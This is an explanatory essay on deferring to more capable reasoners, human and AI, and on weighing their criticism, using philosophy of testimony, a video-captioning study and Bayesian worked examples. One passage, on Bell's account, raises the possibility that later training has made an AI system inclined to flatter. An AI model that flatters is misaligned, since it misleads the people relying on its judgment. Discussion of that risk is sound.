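# Deferring to more capable reasoners, including AI systems, and judging whether their criticism is reliable

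## What does it mean to defer to a more capable reasoner?

Epistemic deference means adopting another's judgment, or moving towards it, because it is theirs and not because one has assessed their reasons. Patients defer to doctors, jurors to forensic witnesses, and many people now to AI systems. Philosophers study it within social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that deals with what people learn from one another. Deference is harder when the other party offers criticism (a claim that a particular piece of work, argument, plan or belief has a defect), because the recipient already holds a view and often has a stake in it.

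Suppose an amateur has written a ten-page proof. A professional mathematician says that a step on page four, where the amateur swaps the order of two limits, is invalid. An AI system given the same proof finds nothing wrong on page four but reports an error on page seven. The amateur sees no fault in either place. Both critics are probably more capable reasoners here, meaning that each is more likely than the amateur to judge correctly whether the steps are valid. That capability may not extend to other domains, and the mathematician may be no better than the amateur at judging a business plan.

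### Deference, persuasion and advice

Suppose the mathematician adds an example, the fraction m/(m + n). It approaches 0 if n grows without limit while m stays fixed, but 1 if m grows without limit while n stays fixed, so the order of the limits matters. An amateur who spends a minute checking this has been persuaded, because the arithmetic would be just as convincing if a stranger had supplied it. But the example shows only that such swaps *can* fail. It doesn't show whether the swap on page four fails or some theorem permits it, and an amateur who takes the mathematician's word on that is deferring. Most responses to criticism probably mix persuasion and deference in this way. Deference also comes in degrees. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the proof and drops to 40 per cent on the mathematician's word has partly deferred.

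A person can also act on advice without believing it. The amateur might hold the paper back from a journal because the mathematician advised it, while still thinking the proof is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives a reason to distinguish belief from action. A doctor whose colleagues cannot decide between surgery and medication can suspend judgment about which is better, but she must still decide what to do, since not operating is also a choice. Similarly, a person may have to act on a criticism before knowing what to believe about it.

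### Peers, superiors, experts and authorities

An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on a question, and an epistemic superior is someone more likely to be right. If you put your own chance of answering correctly at 80 per cent and another person's at 90, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures, you regard her as your superior on that question. She will still be wrong in nearly a third of your disagreements on yes-or-no questions, assuming your errors are independent of hers. The two of you will disagree in 26 cases out of 100 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and she will be right in 18 of those and you in 8.

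In *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors* (2012), the philosopher Bryan Frances uses a more demanding notion. You recognise someone as a superior if, before hearing her opinion, you would have said she was much more likely than you to get the answer right. You know that she has all your evidence and more, is smarter than you, and has investigated the matter for longer. This definition depends on your own estimate of her, so the amateur may regard the mathematician as a superior in this sense and be mistaken.

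"Expert" and "authority" mean different things, though everyday speech treats them as synonyms. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert in a domain as someone who has more true beliefs or fewer false ones than the vast majority of people, and who can use that information to answer new questions. The threshold is vague, but a person doesn't meet it just by avoiding a few popular errors in a field where nearly everyone is wrong. An epistemic authority is a source that is in a much better position than you on a subject and can help you reach the truth about it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) takes a definition of this kind from the philosopher Christoph Jäger and points out that it is relational. A schoolteacher can be an authority for a pupil without being an expert in mathematics, and an expert who refuses to answer questions may be an authority for nobody. The person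 an authority can help, who lacks the knowledge or skill to settle the question directly, is called a layperson or novice.

A reasoner can be better informed, quicker or honest without having the other two qualities. Grundmann, in *Experts*, imagines Max, who knows no higher mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician as a friend and gets an instant answer to anything he asks. Max is very well informed about mathematics but cannot do it himself. A fast and clever thinker, by contrast, may reason flawlessly from incomplete information. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) criticises the habit of placing people in a single order of superiority, because when one person has better evidence and another reasons better in the domain, there may be no single way to rank them.

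Honesty concerns whether critics report what they believe. A well-informed, quick-witted critic with an interest in the outcome can report a defect they don't believe exists, or keep quiet about one they have found. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observed that this matters more to laypeople than to peers. Peers can test a biased colleague's arguments and will discover the bias, whereas a layperson mostly has to accept or reject the arguments without testing them.

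### Plato's doctor and blind reliance

Telling who is more capable is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, as Goldman recounts, Socrates wonders whether a man can examine someone who claims to know something and find out whether he does, and whether he can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. Testing the claimant with medical questions requires enough medical knowledge to mark the answers. Experts can assess one another by comparing a colleague's opinions with their own, but a layperson has no opinions in the domain, or none firm enough to use for comparison.

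John Hardwig gave the problem its modern form. A layperson who defers to an expert has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe a claim. Hardwig held that the layperson's reasons show only that the expert knows the subject, and are not evidence for the claim itself. He still considered the layperson's belief rational, because nobody can gather the evidence for everything they believe, and a person who insisted on doing so would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

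Deferring means losing independence. Hardwig calls a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind", though Goldman notes that Hardwig first wrote "at least partially blind" in his 1991 paper and then dropped the qualifier. Hardwig allowed that laypeople may raise objections, but he held that rationally they must let the expert decide whether an objection is good, even when it still seems good to them.

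Hardwig had in mind a layperson questioning an expert's claim. His rule is awkward when the expert is criticising the layperson's own work. Suppose the amateur replies that the order of the limits cannot matter because the quantities on page four only ever increase as m and n grow. On Hardwig's view, the mathematician must rule on that reply, so the critic judges the defence against their own criticism. Hardwig did allow laypeople to refuse to defer when they have grounds to think that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues, or will not admit a mistake for fear of losing standing. A critic's reluctance to withdraw a criticism belongs on that list, so his exceptions may matter more for criticism than for ordinary expert testimony.

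Goldman thought "blind" was too strong. You have more reason to believe a passer-by who utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition if you know she is a mathematics professor than if she is a nine-year-old child. If your eyes are shut while someone nearby names the make and colour of each passing car, you have some reason to believe them, until you look and see that they are wearing a blindfold. In both cases you assess the source without assessing the claim, and Goldman went on to list the kinds of evidence that let people do this with rival experts. But these cases are easy, since the child isn't pretending to be a professor, and Hardwig had already granted that a layperson can catch the more obvious quacks. Goldman and Hardwig still disagree about the hard cases, where both candidates seem qualified.

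### Three questions about one criticism

Anyone criticized by someone cleverer has to decide who is more capable, whether this particular criticism is right, and how much weight to give it. People usually answer only the first question and let it settle the other two. One of Frances's cases shows why that is a mistake. Two hundred people each add up a list of two-digit numbers, and 192 of them, including you, get 540. Your best friend, who is much better at arithmetic than you, gets 530 and stands by it. He saw the same numbers and was sober and alert. Frances argues that you may keep your answer and stay about as confident in it, because one gifted adder is far more likely to slip than 192 ordinary ones are to all make the same mistake. You can conclude that your friend is wrong this time and still think he is better at arithmetic than you.

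The case depends on having 191 other people agree with you, but the amateur with the proof has nobody. The amateur may be unable to tell whether the criticism is right and must still decide how much to change their view. The circumstances of the critic's judgment matter as well as the critic's general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes time spent, distractions and attentiveness among the factors that determine how well placed a person is to answer a question, so a remark made after a week with the manuscript deserves more weight than the same remark made after a glance. Philosophers also disagree about whether an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons (the pre-emption view) or be weighed together with them (the total evidence view). Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference goes furthest, holding that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever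 feasible, in the wording of the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*.

### How wide is the gap?

The weaker party's options depend on how much of the criticism they can follow. Hardwig listed four ways a layperson may fall short: they may not have carried out the inquiry, may not be competent to carry it out, may be unable to assess the evidence it produced, or may be unable to understand that evidence. These four shortfalls correspond roughly to three sizes of gap between the weaker party and the more capable one.

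When the gap is small, the weaker party can follow every step. The amateur would perhaps never have thought of m/(m + n), but can verify it completely and then has little need to defer. When the gap is moderate, the weaker party can follow only some steps. Hardwig gives the example of research on how mass media affect voters, which he could understand but not appraise because he lacked training in the methods. The amateur is in the same position after learning that a theorem permits the swap under certain conditions, but cannot tell whether the proof meets them. When the gap is large, the weaker party cannot follow any of the steps. Hardwig could not even read the papers that support his belief in relativity.

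The size of the gap depends on the criticism and its form, as well as on the two parties. A mathematician can give an amateur the same objection as a worked counterexample or as a reference to a paper that the amateur cannot read. Sometimes there are no steps to follow. Grundmann cites the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who grasped correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs. A bare verdict of "invalid" from an AI system similarly gives its recipient no steps to follow, even when the recipient is a mathematician.

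### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can count as authorities. On belief-based accounts, an authority must hold beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. Most accounts of testimony also require that the speaker intend the hearer to take the utterance as testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) presumes that current AI systems have no such mental states. If so, they cannot be authorities on these accounts, however accurate they are.

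Hauswald starts from the many similarities between a user's relation to a chatbot and a layperson's relation to an expert. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the three options Hauswald considers: deny that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are authorities, grant them beliefs, or change the definition of an authority so that it doesn't require beliefs. Hauswald changes the definition. On his functional account, a source needs only to be in a superior position and to be useful, meaning that its outputs track the truth reliably enough for the user to adopt the view they suggest. Lange reaches a similar conclusion more directly, arguing that some AI systems so plainly serve as authorities already that belief-based accounts must be wrong. This argument will persuade only people who share the intuition that these systems are authorities.

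Bell objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. The rings of a tree indicate its age very reliably, so they would count as an authority on its age, and authority would mean nothing more than reliability. Jäger's definition avoids this problem because it requires a source to be able and prepared to help, which tree rings are not.

Mizrahi has two other objections. The first is that if language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense of producing speech without regard for truth, their outputs do not deserve the respect due to an authority. The second is that a language model cannot take responsibility for its outputs. The force of the first objection depends on how often the outputs are right, which can be measured, since a source with no regard for truth can still be accurate. The second applies however accurate the model is. It identifies a real difference between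 a language model and a doctor or referee, but readers also defer to textbooks whose authors have died and can no longer take responsibility for them.

The fullest argument against AI authority concerns medicine. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, adopt Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from mastering a good method of inquiry, not from special personal access to the truth. They argue that medicine's method is designed to find causes, while machine learning finds correlations that hold within its data. They conclude that medical AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice as long as the aim of medicine is to learn why something is so as well as what is so. They consider an objection from the philosopher Alex John London that medicine is often as opaque as machine learning, since doctors prescribe lithium as a mood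 stabiliser without knowing why it works. They answer that medical researchers keep trying to close such gaps, through randomised trials among other means, and that accepting a result merely because it works is a pragmatic choice, not an epistemic one.

That last step is doubtful. If a system has been right about most past cases of a certain kind, its record is evidence about the next such case, and evidence is an epistemic reason. The argument is strongest against systems that return only a diagnosis, and weaker against a system that identifies the faulty line of a proof and supplies a counterexample, because the recipient then has a reason they can examine.

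Expertise may be harder for an AI system to attain than authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. A notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, *New Publication*, reports that they allow AI systems only a weak authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with human experts, but say it was only ever meant to show that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

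Bell doubts that redefining the word helps anyone choose between two AI systems that disagree, and instead proposes a working rule, which is to reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier unless a difference between them matters to the question. A track record is the same property in both, but Bell lists sincerity as a property with no counterpart in the AI system. The amateur can therefore ask how often each critic has been right about proofs like this one. For the AI system, though, the question of honesty becomes what its makers left out of the training data and whether later training has made it inclined to flatter.

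## What makes criticism constructive, and is it harder to trust?

When people call criticism constructive, they may mean that the critic wished them well, was polite, made remarks specific enough to act on, or offered a remedy. A criticism can have one of these qualities without the rest. A rude referee may supply a counterexample and a repaired proof, while a kind friend may say only that a story "needs something". Hurley (2021), in *When Should You Compromise?*, lists comments from her career as a novelist, among them "This is just a jumble of words" and "Try again". A well-meaning editor could have written either, but neither specifies what to change.

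From here on, constructive criticism means criticism that includes a way to fix the defect, given what the recipient is trying to do. Good will and courtesy affect whether a recipient listens, but they don't show whether the criticism is true. Specific criticism is easier to check, but purely negative criticism can be just as specific ("line 14 is false when n = 0"). Of these features, only a proposed fix commits the critic to further claims, which could also be wrong.

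### The claims inside a criticism

A critic always claims that a defect exists and nearly always implies that it matters for the recipient's aims. Whether it matters is easy to overlook. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints a critique of a short answer about a US trade list, in which the critic asks the writer to fix a stray capital letter and a misspelling. The paper reasonably classes the critique as constructive, since an editor could make both changes at once. But the critique doesn't tell a reader whether the answer is correct.

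Constructive criticism adds two claims to the two that negative criticism makes: that the proposed change removes the defect, and that it doesn't introduce a worse one. The last claim is the hardest to establish, because it covers everything else in the work. Suppose each of the four claims is 90 per cent likely to be true if the ones before it are. The negative part is then 81 per cent likely to be right (0.9 × 0.9), and the criticism as a whole about 66 per cent (0.9 to the fourth power). The figures are invented, but the whole can never be more likely to be right than the negative part alone. In that sense constructive criticism is harder to trust. However, adding a remedy doesn't make the report of the defect less reliable, and the recipient can accept one without the other.

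A remedy also lets the recipient test a diagnosis without following the critic's reasoning, which is a considerable help to a layperson. Suppose a critic blames a program's crashes on one line and proposes a replacement, and you think it 60 per cent likely that the line is at fault. If it is, the replacement has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the crashes. If it isn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will stop anyway. By Bayes' rule, if you make the change and the crashes stop, your confidence in the diagnosis should rise to about 92 per cent (0.48 ÷ 0.52). If they continue, it should fall to 25 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.48).

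Trying out a suggested change doesn't prove that the critic's reasoning was right, because the change can work for a reason the critic never thought of. It can also hide a symptom and leave its cause in place. And a trial helps only if it is cheap, quick and reversible, so it can't test advice to spend a decade in a different career.

### A proof and a career plan

Suppose the error the AI system reported on page seven of the amateur's proof is a division by x − 1. The amateur has shown that (x − 1)f(x) = (x − 1)g(x) for every real number x, divides both sides by x − 1, and concludes that f and g are equal everywhere. But when x = 1, the equation becomes 0 = 0 whatever f(1) and g(1) are, so the proof doesn't show that f(1) and g(1) are equal. The amateur overlooked this but can now check it in one line without trusting anyone.

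Repairing the proof requires a new argument. If f and g are both continuous, they must agree at 1 because they agree at every point around it, and two sentences will fix the proof. But somebody has to show that they are continuous. If they are not, f(1) might be 3 and g(1) might be 5, in which case the theorem is false and the amateur can only keep a weaker one that excludes x = 1. So a critic who writes "add that f and g are continuous" may have completed the proof, said something false about these functions, or turned the theorem into one the amateur has no use for. The amateur can judge the defect nearly as well as the critic can, but may be much less able to judge the remedy, even though both came in the same comment.

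The best way to fix a practical plan depends on the planner's aims as well as the facts. Suppose a nurse intends to retrain as a statistician. A more capable critic points out that fees and lost wages will come to $90,000, while the new job pays only $6,000 a year more, so she will need 15 years to break even. She can check the division and look up the salaries. The critic then recommends a management post at her hospital, which would bring the same raise immediately. This is excellent advice if she wants money, but if she wants to do research, she may be happy to take 15 years to break even, and the management post would take her further from research.

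Skill in reasoning doesn't reveal aims that nobody has stated. The nurse normally knows what she wants better than a critic does, however clever the critic is. The difficulty is greater with a public policy, because the aims belong to many people who may not agree on them.

Recipients can be unclear about their own aims too. At the Clarion West writers' workshop, Hurley's fellow students called a story of hers violent, offensive, unimaginative and rambling. She took out everything violent or intense, and the group unanimously found the new draft boring. Hurley thinks the revision failed because she didn't know what the story was about and so reacted to every note. She now accepts the comments that bring a book closer to the story she wants to tell and discards the others. This test is sensible for suggested fixes but weaker for reported defects, because an author can use it to dismiss a true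 complaint, such as that the plot contradicts itself, just because it is unwelcome.

### Are readers right about the problem and wrong about the fix?

Many writers treat the two halves of constructive criticism very differently, following a rule usually credited to the novelist Neil Gaiman. His version, from the rules for writing fiction that the *Guardian* collected from authors in 2010, says that people who tell you something doesn't work for them are almost always right, but those who tell you exactly what is wrong and how to fix it are almost always wrong. People who repeat the rule often forget that it covers the detailed diagnosis as well as the fix.

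Mark Rosewater, a designer of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, reached a similar view after answering more than 60,000 questions from players. In Wizards of the Coast's *Twenty Years, Twenty Lessons*, he compares players to patients, who know better than the doctor how they feel but not how to treat it. Players don't know the designer's restrictions or what other players need. In one case that closely fits Gaiman's rule, players complained that a 1999 set of cards had no new mechanics. It had some, but the designers hadn't named them, and players had learned to look for names. The complaint was false as stated, but it pointed to a real defect. A designer who took it literally would have added mechanics to a set that already had enough.

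The favourable half of the rule is most reliable when critics report their own reactions. Readers who say they were bored are nearly always right that they were bored. But one reader's boredom indicates a defect in the work only if the work was meant for that reader. Rosewater himself advises designers to make each component for a particular audience and not to worry if other players dislike it.

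Both halves have exceptions. Even experts are sometimes wrong that there is a problem at all. When Rosewater proposed "split cards", which print two small cards on one, almost everyone else at the company disliked them, and several colleagues tried to remove them from the set. In market research, they were the set's most popular feature. Hurley's agent once asked for more politics early in a novel, then reread it and agreed that the book didn't need it. A critic's suggested fix can also be right. A novelist commenting beneath Hurley's article recalls that the editor David G. Hartwell told him not to kill off a sidekick, the book's only sympathetic character. The novelist kept the character alive and later wrote a string of stories and a novel about him.

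These are anecdotes, and authors probably remember the bad suggestions they resisted better than the good ones they took. Nobody seems to have tested the rule on a large sample of manuscripts. Work by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber may explain it, though. *In praise of negativity* (Farrell, 2020) recounts their view that reasoning evolved so that people could justify themselves to others and catch out other people's bad justifications. People therefore find faults in someone else's argument more easily than in their own. Farrell doesn't apply this to remedies, but a remedy is the critic's own idea, so the critic may be as blind to its faults as the author was to the faults of the original. One of Farrell's readers doubted the premise because research on misinformation suggests people are poor at detecting nonsense.

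Rosewater's explanation is more useful for judging cleverer critics. If fixes fail because readers don't know the constraints, an experienced editor who knows them should often get the fix right, as Hartwell apparently did. A highly capable critic who knows neither the constraints nor the aims is in the same position as Rosewater's players.

### An experiment that degraded criticism

Cen and colleagues studied criticism of a task whose aims were written down. The task was to describe short videos in great detail, following a guide that specified what to mention about subjects, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work. An AI model drafted a caption, and a trained person, usually with experience in film or game production, critiqued it. The model then rewrote the caption, and the critic revised the critique until the caption was accurate, so critics saw at once whether their suggestions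 worked. Drafts needed 1.0 to 1.4 rounds on average, depending on the aspect, so the critics usually got the fix right the first time.

Cen and colleagues require a critique to be accurate (it contains no false points), complete (it misses no errors) and constructive (it gives the correction). To test how much each property matters, they collected about 20,000 sets of draft caption, critique and corrected caption. They kept 5,000 for testing and used the rest to train Qwen3-VL, an openly available model that handles video. They then used language models to spoil one property of the critiques at a time and repeated the training. If the original critique was "the man is wearing black, not white", the inaccurate version might be "the man is wearing blue, not white", and the unconstructive version would be "the man is not wearing white". They made critiques incomplete by deleting one correction.

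The table gives the trained model's results. The caption and critique scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's wording matches the experts'. The middle column shows how often the model preferred the corrected caption to the draft, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Preferred the corrected caption (%) | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
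| Expert critiques, checked by a second expert | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Expert critiques before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Remedies removed | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| One correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| One false point added or substituted | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |
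| None (corrected captions only) | 12.0 | 50.9 | 5.5 |

All three kinds of damage lowered every score, but by different amounts. Removing the suggested fixes did less harm than adding one falsehood to each critique. With inaccurate critiques, the model wrote captions about as well as it did with no critiques, and it was slightly worse than chance at recognising the better caption. Critiques that were true but purely negative were still better than none. The comparison with no critiques is imperfect because that version of the training also left out the labels showing which caption was better.

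The experiment didn't isolate the three properties perfectly either. The instructions for removing remedies required the language model to replace any critique made up only of suggestions with a statement that the caption was accurate, so some of the "non-constructive" critiques were false. Critiques with only one point were also replaced this way when the instructions called for a deletion. Removing remedies therefore probably does less harm than the table indicates. Captioning also differs from most criticism because the remedy is usually just the missing fact, and a model learning from thousands of critiques is in a different position from a person judging one.

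Critics often don't say how to fix a problem when they don't have to fix it themselves. Cen and colleagues examined earlier datasets in which people criticised AI answers but didn't have to correct them. They classed 47 and 49 per cent of the critiques in two OpenAI datasets as non-constructive, and 90 per cent in a dataset about videos.

### How people react to criticism

People also react to how criticism is delivered, and psychologists have studied this more than they have studied remedies. In experiments published in 1988, Robert Baron gave students either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. The destructive version was vague and inconsiderate, and it blamed the student's own failings. Students who received it felt angrier and more tense, and were more inclined to resist or avoid the critic in future. In a second experiment, students who received destructive criticism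 set themselves lower goals on later tasks and were less confident that they could do them. The constructive version was specific and considerate, but it didn't have to contain a remedy. Baron's results therefore give critics a reason to be courteous and precise, but don't show whether critics should also have to propose solutions.

In a 1996 review of 607 measured effects, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but worsened it in more than a third of cases. They proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it shifts attention from the task to the self. Feedback that included the correct solution tended to help more, which is some evidence for including remedies in criticism. Even polite, accurate criticism can make someone's work worse, and false criticism can help by prompting them to check it again.

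*Scheduling criticism*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares criticism to a film spoiler. Once you hear it, you can't go back to thinking without it, and if it comes too early, it can make you abandon an idea that needed more time, even if the critic meant well. The essay concludes that people should control when and from whom they receive criticism. This is plausible for early drafts, but the essay offers no measurements to support it. It also acknowledges that people's worst errors tend to be in their blind spots, which is a problem for anyone who hears only the criticism they asked for.

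### Should critics have to be constructive?

The case for requiring criticism to be constructive rests largely on the time and effort it takes to deal with criticism. A critic can raise ten objections in the time it takes to answer one, and there is always more criticism than anyone has time to hear. Having to propose a remedy makes the critic do some of the work and find out what the recipient is trying to achieve. It also gives the recipient something to try, which is especially useful when the critic's reasoning is too hard to follow. People who run projects also complain that constant negative comments discourage others from attempting anything in public. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose advice Farrell was answering, recommended avoiding the negative as far as possible.

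Requiring critics to offer a remedy would exclude some true criticisms, because some defects have no remedy, or none that anybody knows yet. If f and g differ at 1, no critic can repair the amateur's theorem, but the amateur still needs to know that it is false. A trial showing that a drug doesn't work is valuable even when there is no other drug to offer. The requirement would also silence people who can detect a defect but lack the skill to repair it, like a patient who knows that a treatment is making things worse. It would encourage critics to invent remedies to be heard, and those remedies are likely to be bad. And people could dismiss an unwelcome criticism as unconstructive without discussing whether it is true.

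Karl Popper gave the best-known defence of purely negative findings. He argued that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim, even if nobody has a better generalisation. Imre Lakatos objected that scientists shouldn't count a theory as refuted until a better one exists. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newtonian predictions, but they kept using Newton's theory until Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915. They had reason to keep using it while they lacked a better theory, but this history gives little support to a rule against negative criticism. The astronomers who reported the discrepancy had found something true and important decades before anyone could explain it.

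The person who criticises a claim need not be the one who repairs it. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that a scientific community is objective to the extent that criticism changes what its members believe. For this it needs public places for criticism, shared standards, real responses to what critics say, and equal intellectual authority among qualified members. On this account, critics have to appeal to standards that the other side accepts, but somebody else can supply the remedy. In reply to Farrell, the philosopher Neil Levy argued that it is the intellectual community that benefits from criticism, since the person criticised usually won't see its force. If so, whether the recipient finds a criticism constructive is a poor measure of its value.

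A lighter duty avoids most of these objections. The argumentation theorists van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, suggest that critics who have reasons for their doubts should disclose them. In their example, Bruce asserts that a test tube contains nothing alive because it contains no phosphorus. If Wilma asks only whether he is sure, he can't tell what would satisfy her, and a flat denial would help him no more. But if she asks whether arsenic might be taking the place of phosphorus, Bruce knows what he has to rule out. She can go further and say that she put in microbes that live on arsenic, or argue that biologists should stop assuming that all life needs phosphorus.

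van Laar and Krabbe call this quality "directiveness", meaning how far a criticism tells its target what a successful answer would have to do. Because the duty applies only to reasons the critic already has, it doesn't silence people who have noticed a defect they cannot repair. A critic who knows that the proof fails at x = 1 would have to tell the amateur so, even with no repair to offer.

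## What does a convincing criticism from a cleverer reasoner prove?

A criticism is evidence of a defect only if the critic is more likely to make it when the defect exists than when it doesn't. A critic's detection rate is the share of real defects they report, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they report as defective. These two rates, together with how common defects are among items of that kind (the prior probability), determine how likely a reported defect is to be real.

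### Bayes' rule for a reported defect

Call the prior probability p, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Once the critic has reported a defect, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the item really is defective:

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here pd is the chance that the item is defective and the critic says so, and (1 − p)f is the chance that it is sound and the critic complains anyway.

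Suppose that 20 in every 100 amateur proofs contain a flaw. A brilliant critic flags 90 per cent of the flawed proofs and 30 per cent of the sound ones. That makes 18 correct reports and 24 false alarms, so a proof this critic flags has a 43 per cent chance of being flawed. A duller critic flags half of the flawed proofs and 5 per cent of the sound ones. That makes 10 correct reports and 4 false alarms, so a proof the duller critic flags has a 71 per cent chance of being flawed.

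The amateur should therefore worry more about a complaint from the duller critic, although the brilliant one finds nearly twice as many flaws. Silence from the brilliant critic is more reassuring, because only 2 of the 58 proofs that critic passes are flawed, compared with 10 of the 86 the duller critic passes.

| | Brilliant critic | Duller critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs flagged (out of 20) | 18 | 10 |
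| Sound proofs flagged (out of 80) | 24 | 4 |
| Chance of a flaw after a report | 43% | 71% |
| Chance of a flaw after silence | 3% | 12% |

The calculation is easier in odds. Before anyone reads the proof, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 4. A reported flaw multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 3 for the brilliant critic and 10 for the duller one. If the critic reports nothing, the odds are multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is one seventh for the brilliant critic and about a half for the duller one.

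Odds also make it easy to combine two critics' verdicts. In the amateur's case, the mathematician objected to page four and the AI system found nothing wrong there. Suppose the step on page four has an initial 20 per cent chance of being invalid, the mathematician has the duller critic's rates and the AI system has the brilliant critic's. The odds that the step is invalid are then 1/4 × 10 × 1/7, which is a probability of about 26 per cent, so the AI system's verdict nearly cancels the mathematician's. This calculation assumes that the two critics' errors are independent, which would be false if both had learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook.

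It is debatable whether the brilliant critic in this example is the more capable reasoner. The duller critic gives the right verdict on 86 proofs out of 100 and the brilliant one on 74, whereas approving every proof unread would give the right verdict on 80. The brilliant critic is more accurate than the duller one only when more than about 38 per cent of proofs are flawed. But a critic's verdicts depend both on how well they can distinguish good proofs from bad and on how much suspicion they need before they object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these two things, suggests that the brilliant critic is better at distinguishing the proofs but needs less suspicion to object. On its standard model, if the brilliant critic objected to only 5 per cent of sound proofs, they would still catch about 56 per cent of the flawed ones, slightly more than the duller critic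 does. It is therefore worth asking a brilliant critic which of their objections they are most confident in.

The rates also depend on whether the item being judged is a single step or a whole piece of work. A critic who wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound steps has a 64 per cent chance of finding fault with a flawless proof of 20 steps (1 − 0.95²⁰). So if an able critic finds some fault in a long piece of work, that is weak evidence against the whole, but the critic's objection to a particular line is much stronger evidence against that line.

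### Do harsh critics seem cleverer than they are?

People rarely know a critic's rates, so they have to estimate them from impressions, which the criticism itself can affect. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether people think negative reviewers are more intelligent. According to Hot Air's *A sad fact of life* (2014), she took excerpts from two book reviews by the same person in one issue of the *New York Times*, removed the name, and edited each into a favourable and an unfavourable version. The 55 students who read them thought the unfavourable reviewer was much more intelligent.

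The blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* reproduces the paper's abstract, which describes two studies, one of which used real positive and negative reviews. Readers thought negative reviewers were less likeable but more competent and more expert, even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful.

Such a bias could badly mislead a reader. Suppose an editor takes a referee's harshness for brilliance and assumes that the referee catches 90 per cent of flawed papers and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of sound ones. If a fifth of papers are flawed, the editor will put the chance of a flaw at 82 per cent after a bad report. If the referee actually flags 30 per cent of sound papers, the chance is 43 per cent. The editor has in effect counted the criticism twice, as evidence against the paper and as evidence for the critic.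 Amabile also thought her results helped to explain why intellectually insecure people tend to be critical. Critics who want to look clever have a reason to report defects that aren't there.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and 55 students is a small sample. *Evaluating the evaluator*, a later experiment, found that people thought critics *less* intelligent than those who gave praise when the target was themselves or someone they had just been dealing with. So the bias that Amabile found probably affects bystanders, such as an editor reading a referee's report or the audience of an online argument. The author of the work may have the opposite bias and underrate the critic.

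### Being convinced as a test

A critic usually gives reasons as well as a verdict, and the reasons may convince you. You can treat being convinced as a test result, so Bayes' rule applies to it too. The detection rate is now the share of the critic's true criticisms that convince you, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones that do.

Suppose the brilliant critic flags your proof, which puts the chance of a flaw at 43 per cent, and then explains the objection. If true criticisms convince you 90 per cent of the time and false ones 30 per cent, being convinced raises the chance to 69 per cent. If those rates are 95 and 90 per cent, it rises only to 44 per cent. If the two rates are equal, it stays at 43 per cent.

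Skill in argument tends to raise both the rate at which a critic's true criticisms convince you and the rate at which its false ones do. Since neither rate can exceed 100 per cent, they end up close together. If a critic argues much better than you do, its report of a flaw may therefore deserve a lot of weight even though its explanation deserves hardly any. Failing to be convinced can then be more informative than being convinced. If true criticisms convince you 95 per cent of the time and false ones 90 per cent, a false criticism is twice as likely as a true one to leave you unconvinced, and when that happens the chance of a flaw falls from 43 to 27 per cent.

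### Epistemic learned helplessness

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from experience. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's work of pseudohistory, *Ages in Chaos*. The book convinced him completely, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other fringe authors. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, one traced Noah's Flood to a memory of the fall of Atlantis, and another to a memory of a change in the earth's orbit.

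His argument has four premises:

1. In some subjects, false arguments convince him about as often as true ones do.
2. If so, being convinced is no evidence that an argument's conclusion is true.
3. He can't become a better judge at a price he is willing to pay, because it would take thirty years of studying the ancient Near East.
4. Professors of archaeology are more likely to be right about the subject than fringe authors are.

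He concludes that he should accept what the professors say and ignore arguments to the contrary, however good they seem.

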